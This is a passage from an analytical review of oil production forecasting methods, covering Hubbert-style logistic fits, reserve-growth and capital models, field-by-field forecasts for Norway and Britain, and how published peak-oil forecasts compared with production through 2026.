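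Production from the second cycle was still rising when the record ended in 2018, so the data contained no peak. To start the fit, Canuto and Mazza guessed that production grew fastest in 2018. On a logistic bell, the steepest growth comes 1.32 time constants (τ) before the peak. With a starting τ of three years, this guess put the peak in 2022, and the least-squares fit then moved it to 2020. The early date therefore depended a good deal on the assumption that growth was about to slow.

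The forecast was close in 2020 but much too low by 2024. The two bell curves add up to 11.4 million barrels a day in mid-2020, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts actual production that year at about 11.3 million. But the pandemic had cut demand, and production soon recovered. By 2024 it averaged about 13.2 million barrels a day, while the fitted curves had fallen to 8.6 million. The difference of 4.6 million barrels a day is fifteen times the typical error of the fit.

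The calculated uncertainties gave little warning that the prediction could be wrong. Canuto and Mazza report a standard deviation of less than 10 percent for each parameter of the second bell. This percentage is uninformative for the peak date because they divide the standard deviation by the calendar year, and 10 percent of 2020 is 202 years. But they recognized that the residuals looked more like model errors than data errors, and wrote that only future production could confirm or contradict the prediction.

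They also suspected that a bump around 2015 came from another logistic cycle. Anyone could add that cycle, and then one more for the growth since 2020. Each would improve the fit or leave it unchanged, since least squares can set K to zero for a cycle that doesn't help. This is overfitting, because the extra parameters reproduce accidents in the record that need not recur.

Akaike's criterion only partly protects against adding unnecessary cycles. With 50 yearly observations, adding a three-parameter cycle improves the score if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than about 11 percent. One recession or price boom can produce a bump large enough to meet that threshold, because this form of the criterion assumes that each year's error is independent. Mohr and Evans's variant of Hubbert's model uses short polynomial curves for disrupted years. Brandt counted 11 to 16 additional free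 parameters in one application of this variant.

Fitting past cycles can't predict a new one, even when those cycles are real. No fit to American production before 2000 could have predicted the fracking boom. Michael Lynch complained that adding cycles "destroys the explanatory value of the bell curve", because nobody can tell whether a given peak is the last. The extra parameters are justified when each cycle has its own production record and its own estimate of K, as onshore and offshore fields might, but not when the only evidence for the cycles is bumps in the national total.

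### Letting reserves grow

Jones and Willms, in *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*, blame much of the logistic model's failure on reserve growth. They replace its fixed remaining stock with current reserves, R, which can increase:

dQ/dt = ρQR

dR/dt = −P + αR(1 − βR)

In the first equation, production is proportional to past production and to reserves. In the second, production reduces reserves while new discoveries and better technology add to them. Jones and Willms compare reserves to a wet sponge that one can always squeeze a little more. The constant α sets how fast reserves grow, and β limits that growth. Including the starting values of Q and R, the model has five numbers to estimate.

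If α is zero, every barrel produced reduces reserves by one barrel, and the equations become Hubbert's model. The graph of reserves against cumulative production is then a straight line sloping downward. World reserves rose from 1980 to 2016, so no value of K can make the line fit the data.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves reserves as a function of cumulative production:

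R = 1/β − Q/(1 + a) + cQ^(−a), where a = αβ/ρ

Jones and Willms fitted a, c and β to 37 yearly pairs of R and Q. Their curve falls to zero reserves at 5,484 Gb, their estimate of K, and production peaks when 2,998 Gb has been extracted. To date the peak, they also needed ρ, which they calculated from the 2016 figures alone. This gave a peak in about 2052, at around 50 Gb a year, though they call these estimates rough.

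The predicted peak date of 2052 is less certain than the fitted curve suggests. The model requires ρ = P/(QR) to stay constant, where P is annual production, Q is cumulative production and R is reserves. But between 1980 and 2016 the ratio of reserves to production rose from about 30 to 48 years and cumulative production roughly tripled, so ρ fell by about four-fifths. Using the 1980 value would put the peak around 2023, at an impossible 250 Gb a year. Jones and Willms describe 2052 as an upper bound because other estimates of ρ give earlier dates, but if ρ keeps falling, the peak will come later.

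The model was not tested on withheld years, so the results show only that it fits reserves better than Hubbert's does. A fair test would be to fit it to the figures published by, say, 2000 and predict the next sixteen years. The model is worth using, despite needing more data, where reserve estimates are reliable and follow the same rules throughout. World totals are a poor place to start because there are doubts about OPEC's figures.

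### Adding capital, prices and policy

Another pair of equations replaces past production as the engine of growth. Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, make production depend on the remaining oil, L, and on the capital used to extract and consume it, C:

dL/dt = −kLC

dC/dt = ηkLC − dC

Production is kLC. A fraction η of it becomes new capital, and capital wears out at the rate d. Unlike cumulative production, capital can shrink, so the model can describe an industry in decline more naturally. The model needs three constants (k, η and d) and starting values for the two stocks, L and C.

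Using data from 1965 to 2012, Nakaya and Matsushima estimated that world production would peak in about 2041. They still had to take the initial stock of oil from an outside estimate of K. Their measure of capital includes 64 percent of each year's production, to represent vehicles, roads and other equipment for using oil. Capital and production therefore move together partly because of how capital is defined, so a close fit is weaker evidence for the model. Production since 2012 would be a better test because it was not used in the calibration. The model suits regions with an independent record of wells, rigs or investment.

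Economists usually begin with the owner's choice between selling a barrel now and keeping it for later. Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory compares the profit on the next barrel with the return on other investments. If oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to extract, the owner earns $50. At 5 percent interest, waiting a year makes sense only if that profit will be at least $52.50. In a market where every owner reasons this way, price minus the cost of the next barrel rises at the rate of interest:

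p − marginal cost = λ₀e^(it)

Here p is the price, i is the interest rate and λ₀ is the initial profit on the next barrel. The theory gives a production path once the forecaster adds a demand curve, a cost curve and the size of the stock. But Brandt finds that the theory's simple versions leave out nearly everything specific to oil production.

Statistical models instead start from the record of past production. In Pesaran and Samiei's equation, for example, K varies with prices and Texas quotas, each of which has its own coefficient. Brandt concludes that such models can match past production very well but tend to be accurate only in short-term forecasts. This is partly because a production forecast for 2040 requires that year's oil price and quotas, which may be harder to predict than production.

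Price and policy data are most useful for explaining past production, especially for checking whether depletion or a quota caused a slowdown. They are worth adding to a forecast that covers only a few years, or when a government has already announced a change. For longer forecasts, a forecaster can at least use them to compare scenarios.

### Forecasting one field at a time

Field-by-field models forecast production from each existing field and from fields yet to come, then sum the results, without assuming a shape for national production. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to both countries, which publish production for every field.

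They began with fields already in regular decline, which had produced 94 percent of Norway's oil and 71 percent of Britain's. For each, they fitted a stretched exponential to the production after its peak or plateau:

f(t) = f₀e^(−(t/s)^β)

Here f₀ is production at the start of the decline and s is a time scale. If β is 1, the field loses the same percentage of its production every year. If β is less than 1, that percentage falls as the field ages. For Norway's Oseberg field, β was 0.66 and s was 55 months. After 220 months, the formula gives 8 percent of the initial production, whereas an ordinary exponential with the same s gives 2 percent.

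Fiévet and colleagues then tested each field separately. They cut off its record at each month in turn since the decline began, extended the curve, and compared the forecast with what the field had produced since. They corrected the new forecast for the average error, lowering it by 10 percent if the earlier ones had been 10 percent too high, and used the spread of the errors to give it an interval. Single fields could be very unpredictable. Oseberg's forecast was 70 percent too high in 1999 and about 70 percent too low in 2002, though the error stayed within 20 percent from 2004.

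For irregular fields, they used the average s and chose β so that lifetime production matched the official estimate. If a field had not begun to decline, there was no decline trend to extend, so they treated it as a new discovery.

#### Drawing the undiscovered fields

The model divides fields into "giants", which have produced more than 50 million barrels, and "dwarfs", which have produced less. The usual threshold for a giant is ten times higher. To estimate how many of each remain, Fiévet and colleagues treated discovery as a random draw that favors large fields, much as Barouch and Kaufman did for Leduc. The chance is proportional to size:

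chance that the next find is in class j = (n_j − m_j)S_j / sum of the same product over both classes

Here n_j is the number of fields that exist in class j, m_j is the number already found, and S_j is the size of each field. Suppose four large fields of 200 million barrels each and 64 small fields of 20 million barrels each remain to be found. Multiplying number by size gives 800 for the large fields and 1,280 for the small ones, so the next discovery has a 38 percent chance (800/2,080) of being a large field.

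Multiplying these chances along the actual sequence of discoveries gives the likelihood of that sequence for any assumed n_j. Fiévet and colleagues tried all plausible combinations of n_j. For Norway, they estimated a total of 88 dwarfs, of which 24 were known, and 56 giants, of which 52 were known. For Britain, they estimated 208 dwarfs, of which 162 were known, and 100 giants, of which 99 were known.

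The forecast combines these estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with different random draws.

1. Draw a total number of dwarfs and giants, favoring the more likely combinations.
2. Fit a logistic curve to the number of fields discovered in each class, using the drawn totals as limits. Its slope gives the average rate of future discoveries.
3. Give each new field a size drawn from the distribution for its class, and the average production profile of that class.
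4. Add up the production of all the new fields.
5. Repeat the simulation, average the results, and add the forecast for existing fields.

The average came from 1,000 simulations. The model still uses a logistic curve, but to describe the number of discoveries rather than oil production.

#### The hindcast and the years since

To test the whole method, Fiévet and colleagues used data up to 2008 to forecast production to 2014. They compared the result with an extrapolation of each country's total production, their version of the standard Hubbert approach. They also used both methods to forecast production from 2014 to 2030, first with data up to 2008 and then with data up to 2014, and compared the forecasts.

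| | Norway, total production | Norway, field by field | UK, total production | UK, field by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for 2008–2014 | 19% too low | 2% too low | 16% too low | 5% too low |
| Forecast for 2014–2030, data to 2008 | 0.8 Gb | 5.2 Gb | 0.8 Gb | 2.8 Gb |
| Forecast for 2014–2030, data to 2014 | 3.9 Gb | 5.7 Gb | 1.8 Gb | 3.0 Gb |

The quantities in barrels are from the published version, *A general improved methodology to forecasting future oil production* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2015), because they are about thirty times too small in the 2014 version.

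This is evidence that the field model forecasts better, as well as fitting better. With six more years of data, the Hubbert-style forecast for Norway became five times as large, while the field model's changed by only 10 percent. But the test covers only one cutoff date and two neighboring countries, and Fiévet and colleagues could not start earlier because too few large fields had been declining for long enough. They also did not compare the model with a simple rule, such as a constant yearly decline.

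The model has fit production since 2014 much less well. Its projections of oil imports imply that Norway would produce about 1.0 million barrels a day in 2020 and 0.7 million in 2025. Norway actually produced about 1.69 million in 2020, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Production figures December 2020*. The agency, since renamed the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, puts 2025 production at 106 million cubic meters, or 1.83 million barrels a day, in *Production, operating Fields and investments*. That was the highest since 2009 and more than two and a half times the forecast.

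The forecast total of 5.7 Gb, plus or minus 0.3 Gb, for 2014 to 2030 was also too low. Norway's lowest production in this period was 1.41 million barrels a day in 2019, as Sweetcrude Reports noted. Even at that rate, Norway would have produced 6.2 Gb in the twelve years to the end of 2025. The Hubbert-style forecast of 3.9 Gb was further off.

The projections imply that British production would fall from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2014 to 0.6 million in 2020. Offshore production instead rose to 0.934 million in the last quarter of 2015, according to PE Media Network, as projects approved before oil prices fell began producing.

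The Johan Sverdrup field accounts for much of the Norwegian error. Companies discovered it in 2010 and began production in October 2019. The EIA gives its reserves as 2.7 Gb, almost half of the model's forecast for the entire country. The simulation allowed for about four more giant fields, but most fields above the 50-million-barrel threshold are far smaller than Johan Sverdrup. In 2025 the field supplied close to 40 percent of Norway's oil. Without it, production would have been about 1.1 million barrels a day, still well above the forecast.

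Longer-lived fields help explain the rest. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate lists several that are producing 10 to 30 years longer than planned because of new wells and better knowledge of the reservoirs. A curve fitted to a field's past decline can't account for later investment that slows the decline.

#### Using the companies' plans

Johan Sverdrup was already known in 2014, so a forecaster could have replaced one of the simulated giants with the real field. Announced projects are probably the most valuable addition to such a model, but the companies' forecasts need correcting. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) compared forecasts for 71 Norwegian fields with their actual production. Over the first five years, the fields produced about 20 percent less than expected. From the fourth year to the tenth, ranges that should have contained 80 percent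 of outcomes contained only about half.

The average shortfall disappeared by about the tenth year, partly because companies had put more money into the successful fields and abandoned some of the disappointing ones. A forecaster could therefore lower the early production in a company's plan, widen the range, and allow for a longer field life.

National forecasts can also be too high. In early 2020, the Norwegian authorities expected production of 2.02 million barrels a day in 2024, according to Sweetcrude Reports. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Production figures December 2024* reports 1.79 million barrels a day for that month, 12 percent less than the forecast.

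Brandt considers field-by-field models the most promising type for the short and medium term, but many rely on private databases and unpublished judgments. Two consulting firms had such models. PFC Energy expected an early peak, while Cambridge Energy Research Associates was much more optimistic, and outsiders could not check which assumptions caused the difference.

The work is worthwhile where field data are public, most large fields are already declining, and the forecast covers about five to ten years. A discovery takes roughly that long to produce its first oil, so most of the fields that matter will already be known. Norsk Petroleum's *Production forecasts* (2026) says that Norway's production beyond that period depends on new discoveries, decisions to develop them and further investment in existing fields. None of these can be predicted from a field's past production.

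## How published peak forecasts turned out

A peak forecast gives a date and also implies a height for the peak, a rate of decline after it and a total, K. Each of the four needs its own score, because a forecast can get any one of them right and the others wrong. People usually judge a forecast by its date, but a correct date can come from two errors that cancel.

### Hubbert's forecasts of 1956

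Hubbert's 1956 paper forecast dates for eight production peaks. Two were for US oil, based on different assumed totals, and the other six were for US gas, Texas oil, Texas gas, world oil, US coal and world coal. The table shows how the four most important forecasts turned out.

| Forecast | Peak date | Peak height | Decline after the peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil, higher case | Forecast 1970, actual 1970 | Forecast about 3 Gb a year, actual 3.5 Gb | Slower than forecast, then reversed | Forecast 200 Gb, over 250 Gb produced by 2025 |
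| US oil, preferred case | Forecast 1965, actual 1970 | Forecast 2.7 Gb a year, actual 3.5 Gb | Slower than forecast, then reversed | Forecast 150 Gb, passed around 1990 |
| US natural gas | Forecast about 1970, actual 1973 | Forecast 14 trillion cubic feet a year, actual about 22 trillion | Reversed | Forecast 850 trillion cubic feet, passed in the 1990s |
| World oil | Forecast about 2000, no lasting peak by 2025 | Forecast 12.5 Gb a year, passed in 1967 | Not begun | Forecast 1,250 Gb, passed in the 2010s |

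Hubbert's famous date for the US oil peak came from the higher of his two assumed totals. The lower total, which he preferred, gave a date five years too early. Both forecasts put the peak rate too low. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* puts the forecast peak at around 3 Gb a year, and actual production in 1970 was about a sixth higher.

Hubbert expected US oil production to fall about as fast as it had risen. He said better recovery methods might slow the decline, and production did fall more slowly. A logistic curve calculated from the 1956 figures, with an assumed total of 200 Gb, gives production of 1.1 Gb for 2008. The United States produced 1.8 Gb that year, before fracking had much effect.

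The decline then reversed, and US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives a record of 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, or 5.0 Gb for the year, which is over 40 percent above the 1970 peak. The same logistic curve gives 1.2 million barrels a day for 2025, so production was nearly twelve times the prediction. About half of US production comes from the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, an old oil province that companies have drilled again for tight oil.

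Of the higher case's four predictions, only the date of the first peak was exactly right. The predicted height was a little low, and the total and the long decline were wrong.

The gas forecast turned out much the same way, but with a larger error in the height of the peak. Hubbert used the geologist Wallace Pratt's total of 850 trillion cubic feet. He thought 14 trillion a year was about the highest peak that would leave room for a long decline. Production peaked only three years later than forecast, but at about 22 trillion. The paper already contained a sign that the forecast peak might be too low. Pratt had also estimated gas consumption for 1975, and Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve through that estimate without a total well above 850 trillion. He kept the total and drew a curve that didn't pass through the estimate. Production in 1975 was about 20 trillion cubic feet.

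Hubbert's later model moved the gas peak to 1976, but by 2005 production was about twice what that model predicted, and shale gas has since raised it far above the 1973 peak. The EIA expects exports of liquefied gas alone to average 18 billion cubic feet a day in 2026 (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, October 2026). That is 6.6 trillion cubic feet a year, nearly half of the peak Hubbert forecast for the whole country's production.

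These eight forecasts are not independent. Hubbert checked Pratt's gas total by multiplying the remaining oil by the ratio of gas to oil in proved reserves, which gave 860 trillion cubic feet. If the oil total was too low, this check would also be too low. For Texas, he took 40 percent of each national total. He expected Texas oil production to peak in about 1965, but it peaked in 1972.

The forecasts put the peaks of both world and US coal production at about 2150, so it is too early to test the world date. World production has already passed the assumed peak height of three times the 1956 rate. US production peaked in 2008, more than a century early and at little more than twice the 1956 rate. It peaked then because power companies switched to gas, wind and solar power, although most of the recoverable coal is still in the ground.

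### Splitting the error for world oil

Hubbert's world forecast had errors in the assumed total K, the time constant τ and the assumed shape of the curve, which affect the date and height of the peak differently. To separate these effects, the table starts with the logistic curve that has Hubbert's total of 1,250 Gb and peak rate of 12.5 Gb a year, then corrects each input. The corrected K is 3,130 Gb, production to 2016 plus proved reserves, and the corrected τ is the value that matches production of 5 Gb a year in 1956.

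| Inputs | K (Gb) | τ (years) | Peak date | Peak rate (Gb a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert's total and peak rate | 1,250 | 25.0 | 2021 | 12.5 |
| Only K corrected | 3,130 | 25.0 | 2045 | 31 |
| Only τ corrected | 1,250 | 16.4 | 1998 | 19 |
| Both corrected | 3,130 | 17.1 | 2017 | 46 |

The errors in K and τ nearly cancel in their effect on the peak date. Correcting K delays the peak by 18 to 24 years and correcting τ brings it forward by 22 to 28 years, depending on which is corrected first. Correcting both brings it forward by only four years. Hubbert's freehand curve, which peaked well before the midpoint, accounts for the 21 years between 2000 and 2021.

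The errors in K and τ multiply in their effect on the peak rate. The larger K raises it by a factor of 2.5 and the shorter τ by a factor of about 1.5, so K accounts for roughly 70 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The forecast failed early, when production passed 12.5 Gb a year in 1967, because Hubbert had assumed that growth would slow much sooner than it did. The choice of K had almost nothing to do with this failure. With τ set from 1956 production, raising K from 1,250 to 3,130 Gb increases the calculated rate for 1967 by only about 5 percent.

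Even the corrected curve peaks at 46 Gb a year, well above the roughly 34 Gb the world produced in 2016. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crises of the 1970s, long before depletion could have slowed it that much, and no value taken from the 1956 record could have reflected that slowdown. The corrected total is also uncertain because it leaves out future discoveries but includes liquids from natural gas.

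### World forecasts since the 1970s

In 1974 Hubbert moved his forecast of the world oil peak to 1995, assuming trends at the time continued. Instead, world oil consumption fell in the early 1980s, and production was still growing in 1995.

The geologist Colin Campbell first forecast a peak in 1989, then in 2004, then in 2010. Between 1989 and 2002 he raised his world total from 1,575 to 1,950 Gb. Each extra billion barrels delays the model's peak by about five days, so the added 375 Gb accounts for only about five of the 21 years by which his date moved. In 1998 Campbell and Laherrère wrote in *Scientific American* that conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010, based on a total of about 1,800 Gb.

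Kenneth Deffeyes, who popularized Hubbert linearization, put the peak in 2005, with a range of 2003 to 2006, and wrote that nothing plausible could postpone it until 2009. *The Future of Oil*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Benes, Chauvet and colleagues, 2012), checked the straight line behind this forecast. World data followed the line closely from 1983 to 2003, the last year Deffeyes used, but began to rise above it immediately afterward. Production did not fall after 2005, but it did not return to its earlier growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, even though prices more than tripled before the 2008 recession.

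Several more forecasts appeared during this plateau. Mohr and Evans (2008) put the peak of conventional oil in 2013 for an assumed total of 2,200 Gb, and between 2010 and 2025 for totals of 2,000 to 3,000 Gb. Nashawi and colleagues (2010) fitted several cycles to each country's production and forecast a peak in 2014. Gallagher (2011) fitted a single logistic to world production and concluded that it had peaked in 2009.

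| Forecast | Oil counted | Predicted peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1974 | Crude oil | 1995 | Production kept rising |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Conventional oil | Before 2010 | Roughly level after 2005 |
| Deffeyes, 2001 | Crude oil | 2003–2006 | A plateau, then about 12% higher by 2018 |
| Mohr and Evans, 2008 | Conventional oil | 2013 if K is 2,200 Gb | Roughly level |
| Nashawi and colleagues, 2010 | Crude oil | 2014, at 28.8 Gb a year | About 30 Gb in 2018 |
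| Gallagher, 2011 | Crude oil and other petroleum liquids | 2009, at 30.4 Gb a year | About 34 Gb in 2016 |

The forecasts for all crude oil were wrong. Forecasts for conventional oil are harder to judge because the result depends on which oil is counted as conventional.

Most of these forecasts were too pessimistic. Econbrowser's *Peak oil and price incentives* describes work by the economist John Boyce, who applied the Hubbert–Deffeyes method to a variety of data sets and periods and found it systematically too pessimistic. Boyce also fitted the same kind of line to the production of 21 crops, and it implied that all of them were heading for exhaustion. Farmers can grow crops every year, so this result shows that the method responds to any slowdown in the growth of cumulative production, whether or not a resource is being depleted.

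Forecasters who ignored depletion did no better in the 2000s. Benes and colleagues report that the EIA's 2001 forecast of world oil supply in 2010 was 8.7 million barrels a day too high. Campbell's 2003 forecast for the same year was 4.5 million too low. These figures slightly overstate Campbell's advantage, because he counted only about three-quarters of the oil that the EIA did and made his forecast two years later. As a share of the oil each counted, the errors were about 7 percent for Campbell and 10 percent for the EIA.

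The EIA's early forecasts assumed that supply would meet any level of demand. Between 2001 and 2010, the agency cut its forecast of world production in 2020 by 25 million barrels a day, from roughly 120 million. Production had not reached 120 million by 2025.

Benes and colleagues tried to combine both views. They kept Hubbert's straight line but let production rise with the current oil price and with the average price four to six years earlier, since new projects take at least four years. In tests on withheld data, their model predicted prices much better than assuming no change. Its central forecast, which had wide error bands, was that the real price of oil would nearly double over the following decade. Prices fell instead. Oil averaged $104 a barrel in 2011, and Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged $69 in 2025, before any correction for inflation.

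### Thirty-six scenarios and eleven years of data

Hallock and colleagues carried out the most careful test of this kind of model in 2014, when they compared their earlier scenarios for 46 countries with production from 2002 to 2012. The 36 scenarios combine low, middle and high totals with different assumptions about demand, limits on yearly growth and the point at which decline begins.

Two definitions of conventional oil were tested. The narrow one excludes heavy oil, oil from water deeper than 500 meters and most polar oil. The broad one, based on USGS practice, includes all of these if they are in a distinct reservoir, but excludes oil sands, Venezuela's extra-heavy oil and shale. In 2008 the broad definition covered about 8 percent more oil than the narrow one.

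| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Actual peak | 24.4 Gb in 2005 | 25.7 Gb in 2005 |
| Peak in the best scenario | 23.9 Gb in 2004 | 25.5 Gb in 2011 |
| Error in 2012, best scenario with a low K | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Error in 2012, best scenario with a middle K | 20% | 13% |
| Countries closest to the low K | 30 of 46 | 27 of 46 |
| Countries closest to the middle K | 7 | 8 |
| Countries closest to the high K | 8 | 9 |
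| Countries with no clear result | 1 | 2 |

The low totals add up to 1,900 Gb for the world (misprinted in the abstract as 1.9 Gb). Under the broad definition, 26 countries are closest to the low K according to the text, but the table has 27, which is the number needed to bring the count to 46. Under the narrow definition, the 30 countries produced 77 percent of the oil.

Production followed the forecasts closely in Argentina, Brazil, China, Denmark, Indonesia, Mexico, Norway, Syria and the United Kingdom. In Colombia and Oman, production first declined, as the low assumed totals implied, and then began new cycles of growth. War and sanctions made Iraq impossible to classify.

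An error of 0.1 percent after eleven years looks remarkable, but several things make it weaker evidence than it seems.

Hallock and colleagues chose the best scenarios after seeing the results. The best scenario for the narrow definition limits each country's growth to 5 percent a year. With the same settings, the forecast for the broad definition is 10 percent too low, and the best scenario for that definition has a limit of 7.5 percent. A low total also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. With a growth limit of 15 percent, high demand and decline starting at 60 percent, the scenario with the low total overshoots in 2012 by more than any scenario with the high total.

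They also updated the starting figures for 2001, which raised starting world production by 5.7 percent, so these were not quite the original forecasts. Errors in individual countries partly canceled out in the world total. Adjusting the settings country by country to match the data made the world forecast slightly less accurate.

The index used to score the scenarios is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls to −1 as errors grow. The best scores were 0.68 for the narrow definition and 0.73 for the broad one. By the index's formula, a flat line at the actual average for the eleven years scores exactly 0.5. Nobody could have known that average in 2002, but production varied so little that even a flat line does well.

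The rejection of larger totals is weaker still. With low demand growth, all twelve scenarios with a middle or high K miss the 2012 figure for the narrow definition by nearly the same amount, 4.6 to 4.9 Gb. Raising K from 2,900 to 3,900 Gb made almost no difference because few of the countries that supply most of the oil had reached their point of decline, so production in these scenarios follows assumed demand. The miss therefore shows that demand for conventional oil grew more slowly than assumed, which could happen with any large K. Hallock and colleagues reply that prices more than tripled, so producers had a strong incentive to extract more if they could. That argument is fair for countries that produce at capacity but poor for OPEC members that restrict output, and several Middle Eastern countries were among those whose production fitted totals even below the low estimate.

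The years after 2012 provide a better test because their production figures did not exist when the forecast was made. For the broad definition, the country-by-country version projected a fall of 11 million barrels a day by 2020 and 27 million by 2030. World crude production was about 82 million barrels a day in 2019. Subtracting roughly 8 million for American shale and a little over 3 million for oil sands and Venezuelan extra-heavy oil leaves about 71 million, almost the same as in 2005, so the projected decline had not begun.

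Hallock and colleagues were right about growth, however. They thought it next to impossible to raise conventional production by even 1 percent a year until 2030. By their calculation, that would take an extra 0.76 million barrels a day every year, on top of the 3 to 4 million needed to replace what old fields lose. Conventional production did not grow, but companies kept replacing the losses, and the model had not allowed for that replacement.

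A plateau this long is also evidence against the low total of 1,900 Gb. In Hubbert's model, production declines once half the total has been produced. If that point was reached by about 2005, another twenty years at 25 Gb a year would bring the share produced to about three-quarters. The remaining 450 Gb would last 18 years at that rate.

### Did conventional oil peak?

Supporters of the peak forecasts often say the forecasts were right about conventional oil. In 2011 Fatih Birol, then chief economist of the International Energy Agency, said that world crude production had peaked in 2006. Nearly all the growth in crude production between 2005 and 2018 came from American shale and Canadian oil sands, which supports the claim. The oil that replaced conventional growth also cost more. Hallock and colleagues report an average price of $91 a barrel from 2008 to 2012, three times the average from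 1986 to 2000.

But the claim is narrower than the forecasts. Campbell and Deffeyes expected production to decline, and it leveled off instead. What counts as conventional oil is also a matter of judgment. UKERC includes light oil from shale, and under that definition there was no peak in the 2000s. A forecaster who excludes each new source of oil once it becomes important can defend almost any peak date. To avoid this, forecasters have to set the definition before making the forecast, as Hallock and colleagues did in their original work.

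For someone planning around oil supplies, total oil production matters more than conventional production alone. A forecast that conventional oil would peak in 2005 was a useful warning about cost, but it was wrong about how much oil there would be.

### Regions where decline followed

The clearest successes are in individual regions. British production peaked in 1999 at about 2.7 million barrels a day and had fallen to around 0.6 million by 2024. It fell as depletion should make it fall, since rising prices in the 2000s did not bring it back and no quota limited British companies. A new field or a group of projects could interrupt the fall, as in 2015, but not reverse it.

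Norway's production also fell steeply after its peak in 2001, but in 2025 it was higher than in any year since 2009, largely because of one giant field. In Alaska, after decades of decline, the EIA expects two projects on the North Slope to raise production by 13 percent in 2027. Neither increase returns production to its old peak, but both put it above the late part of a symmetric curve.

A century of decline doesn't guarantee that a peak was final. In 1956, Hubbert used Ohio's oil production to show how the output of an exhaustible resource behaves. It rose sharply from 1884, peaked in about 1896 and then fell slowly and steadily. Fracking in the Utica shale has since taken Ohio's production above its 1896 peak.

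### Brandt's verdict and the problem of selection

In *Review of mathematical models of future oil supply*, Brandt (2010) classified 45 models from the previous century, from hand-drawn curves to economic simulations. He concluded that existing models had "fared poorly in predicting global oil production" and that the evidence did not favor any one type. He saw the most promise in simulations that combine physical and economic limits.

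Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt’s “Review of Mathematical Models of Future Oil Supply”* (2010) quotes Brandt's view that a simple curve could probably predict the decade of the peak if the total was right and no large shock occurred. He thought this was often of little practical use, because large shocks and large errors in the total had happened before. More detailed models, in his view, would probably do better over a few years but not over decades. He found no scientific justification for using any of the models to name a peak year.

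Defenders had two replies, both found in *Oil futures* (2010), a comparison of world forecasts. It found that large differences in the assumed total made relatively little difference to the peak date, and that forecasts of a conventional peak after 2030 rested on assumptions that were "at best optimistic and at worst implausible". These findings support naming a rough period, but the exact date is still uncertain, and the plateau since 2005 has lasted longer than most early forecasts allowed.

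Hallock and colleagues agreed with Brandt that hardly anyone checked models against later data, but argued that their own model had passed such a check over eleven years. They also blamed some of the confusion on modelers who compared a total for conventional oil with production that included shale. Correcting this mistake makes several forecasts look better, but it doesn't answer Brandt, because the decline their own model projected after 2012 did not happen.

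According to Brandt's review, at least four publications before Hubbert's had drawn bell-shaped curves of future US oil production. At least seven estimates from the 1950s put the peak between 1963 and 1973, roughly the range between Hubbert's two dates. All of them set the total too low, so other methods also found the date without an accurate total.

Since several people predicted the American peak, Hubbert's method may deserve little special credit. Their success may also mean that the peak was predictable to within about five years. That is a reasonable conclusion for the United States in the 1950s, where fast growth meant the date could shift only a little, but it doesn't apply to regions with slower growth or larger untapped resources.

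People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. In 1919 David White, the chief geologist of the USGS, wrote that US production would soon pass its peak, possibly within three years. Production grew for another half century. A fair test of the method would include White's forecast, the world peaks wrongly forecast for 1989, 1995 and 2000, and the other seven peaks in Hubbert's paper, as well as the forecast for 1970. Hubbert gave two dates for the US peak, and he thought 1970 was the less likely one.

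A set of scenarios creates a similar problem. With 36 scenarios, one is likely to be near the outcome, and choosing it afterwards shows little about what a forecaster could have known beforehand. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) contains 11 scenarios and describes itself as an analysis of alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". This acknowledges the uncertainty, but the scenarios can't be scored as forecasts unless the forecaster also says how likely each one is.

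### Production and outlooks in 2026

US oil production was still setting records in 2026. In November 2025 the EIA expected a slight fall, from 13.59 million barrels a day in 2025 to 13.58 million in 2026, according to Shafaq News' *Global oil inventories to swell through 2026, EIA warns* (2025). In January 2026 it predicted a further fall to 13.3 million in 2027. By October it expected 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

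In nine months, the forecast of American oil production in 2027 rose by a million barrels a day, more than Britain produces. The increase came mainly from higher prices, as no new oil province had been found. American crude rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026. According to the EIA, companies in the two largest basins of the Permian region need $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, so drilling became much more profitable. Four large projects in the Gulf of Mexico also helped, raising production there by 10 percent in the first half of the year. In January, it had looked possible that low prices would make 2025 the peak year for American production, but the higher prices removed that possibility.

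In November 2025 the EIA estimated that world production of crude oil and other liquid fuels was about 106 million barrels a day that year. In 2026 fighting in the Middle East disrupted supply. The September edition of the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* describes producers shutting wells because they could not export their oil. Iran attacked tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States blockaded Iranian exports, and shipments from Saudi Arabia's Red Sea port of Yanbu fell by about half in August. The EIA expected Brent crude to average $96 a barrel for the year.

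If yearly output falls in 2026, the cause will be war, but a logistic fit would count the missing barrels as depletion.

Most current arguments about a world peak concern demand. In 2024 the IEA expected oil demand to peak by 2030, mainly because electric vehicles would replace gasoline cars. In its 2025 outlook, the agency still expected demand to level off around 2030 if governments carried out the policies they had announced. In another scenario, with only existing policies, demand grows to about 113 million barrels a day by 2050. OPEC expected in its 2025 outlook that demand would reach about 123 million barrels a day by then, with no peak.

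Forecasts of peak demand can't confirm or refute Hubbert's model, because they depend on vehicles, policies and incomes. Production could follow the same curve whether falling demand or depletion ended its growth, so distinguishing the two causes requires other evidence, such as prices and idle capacity.

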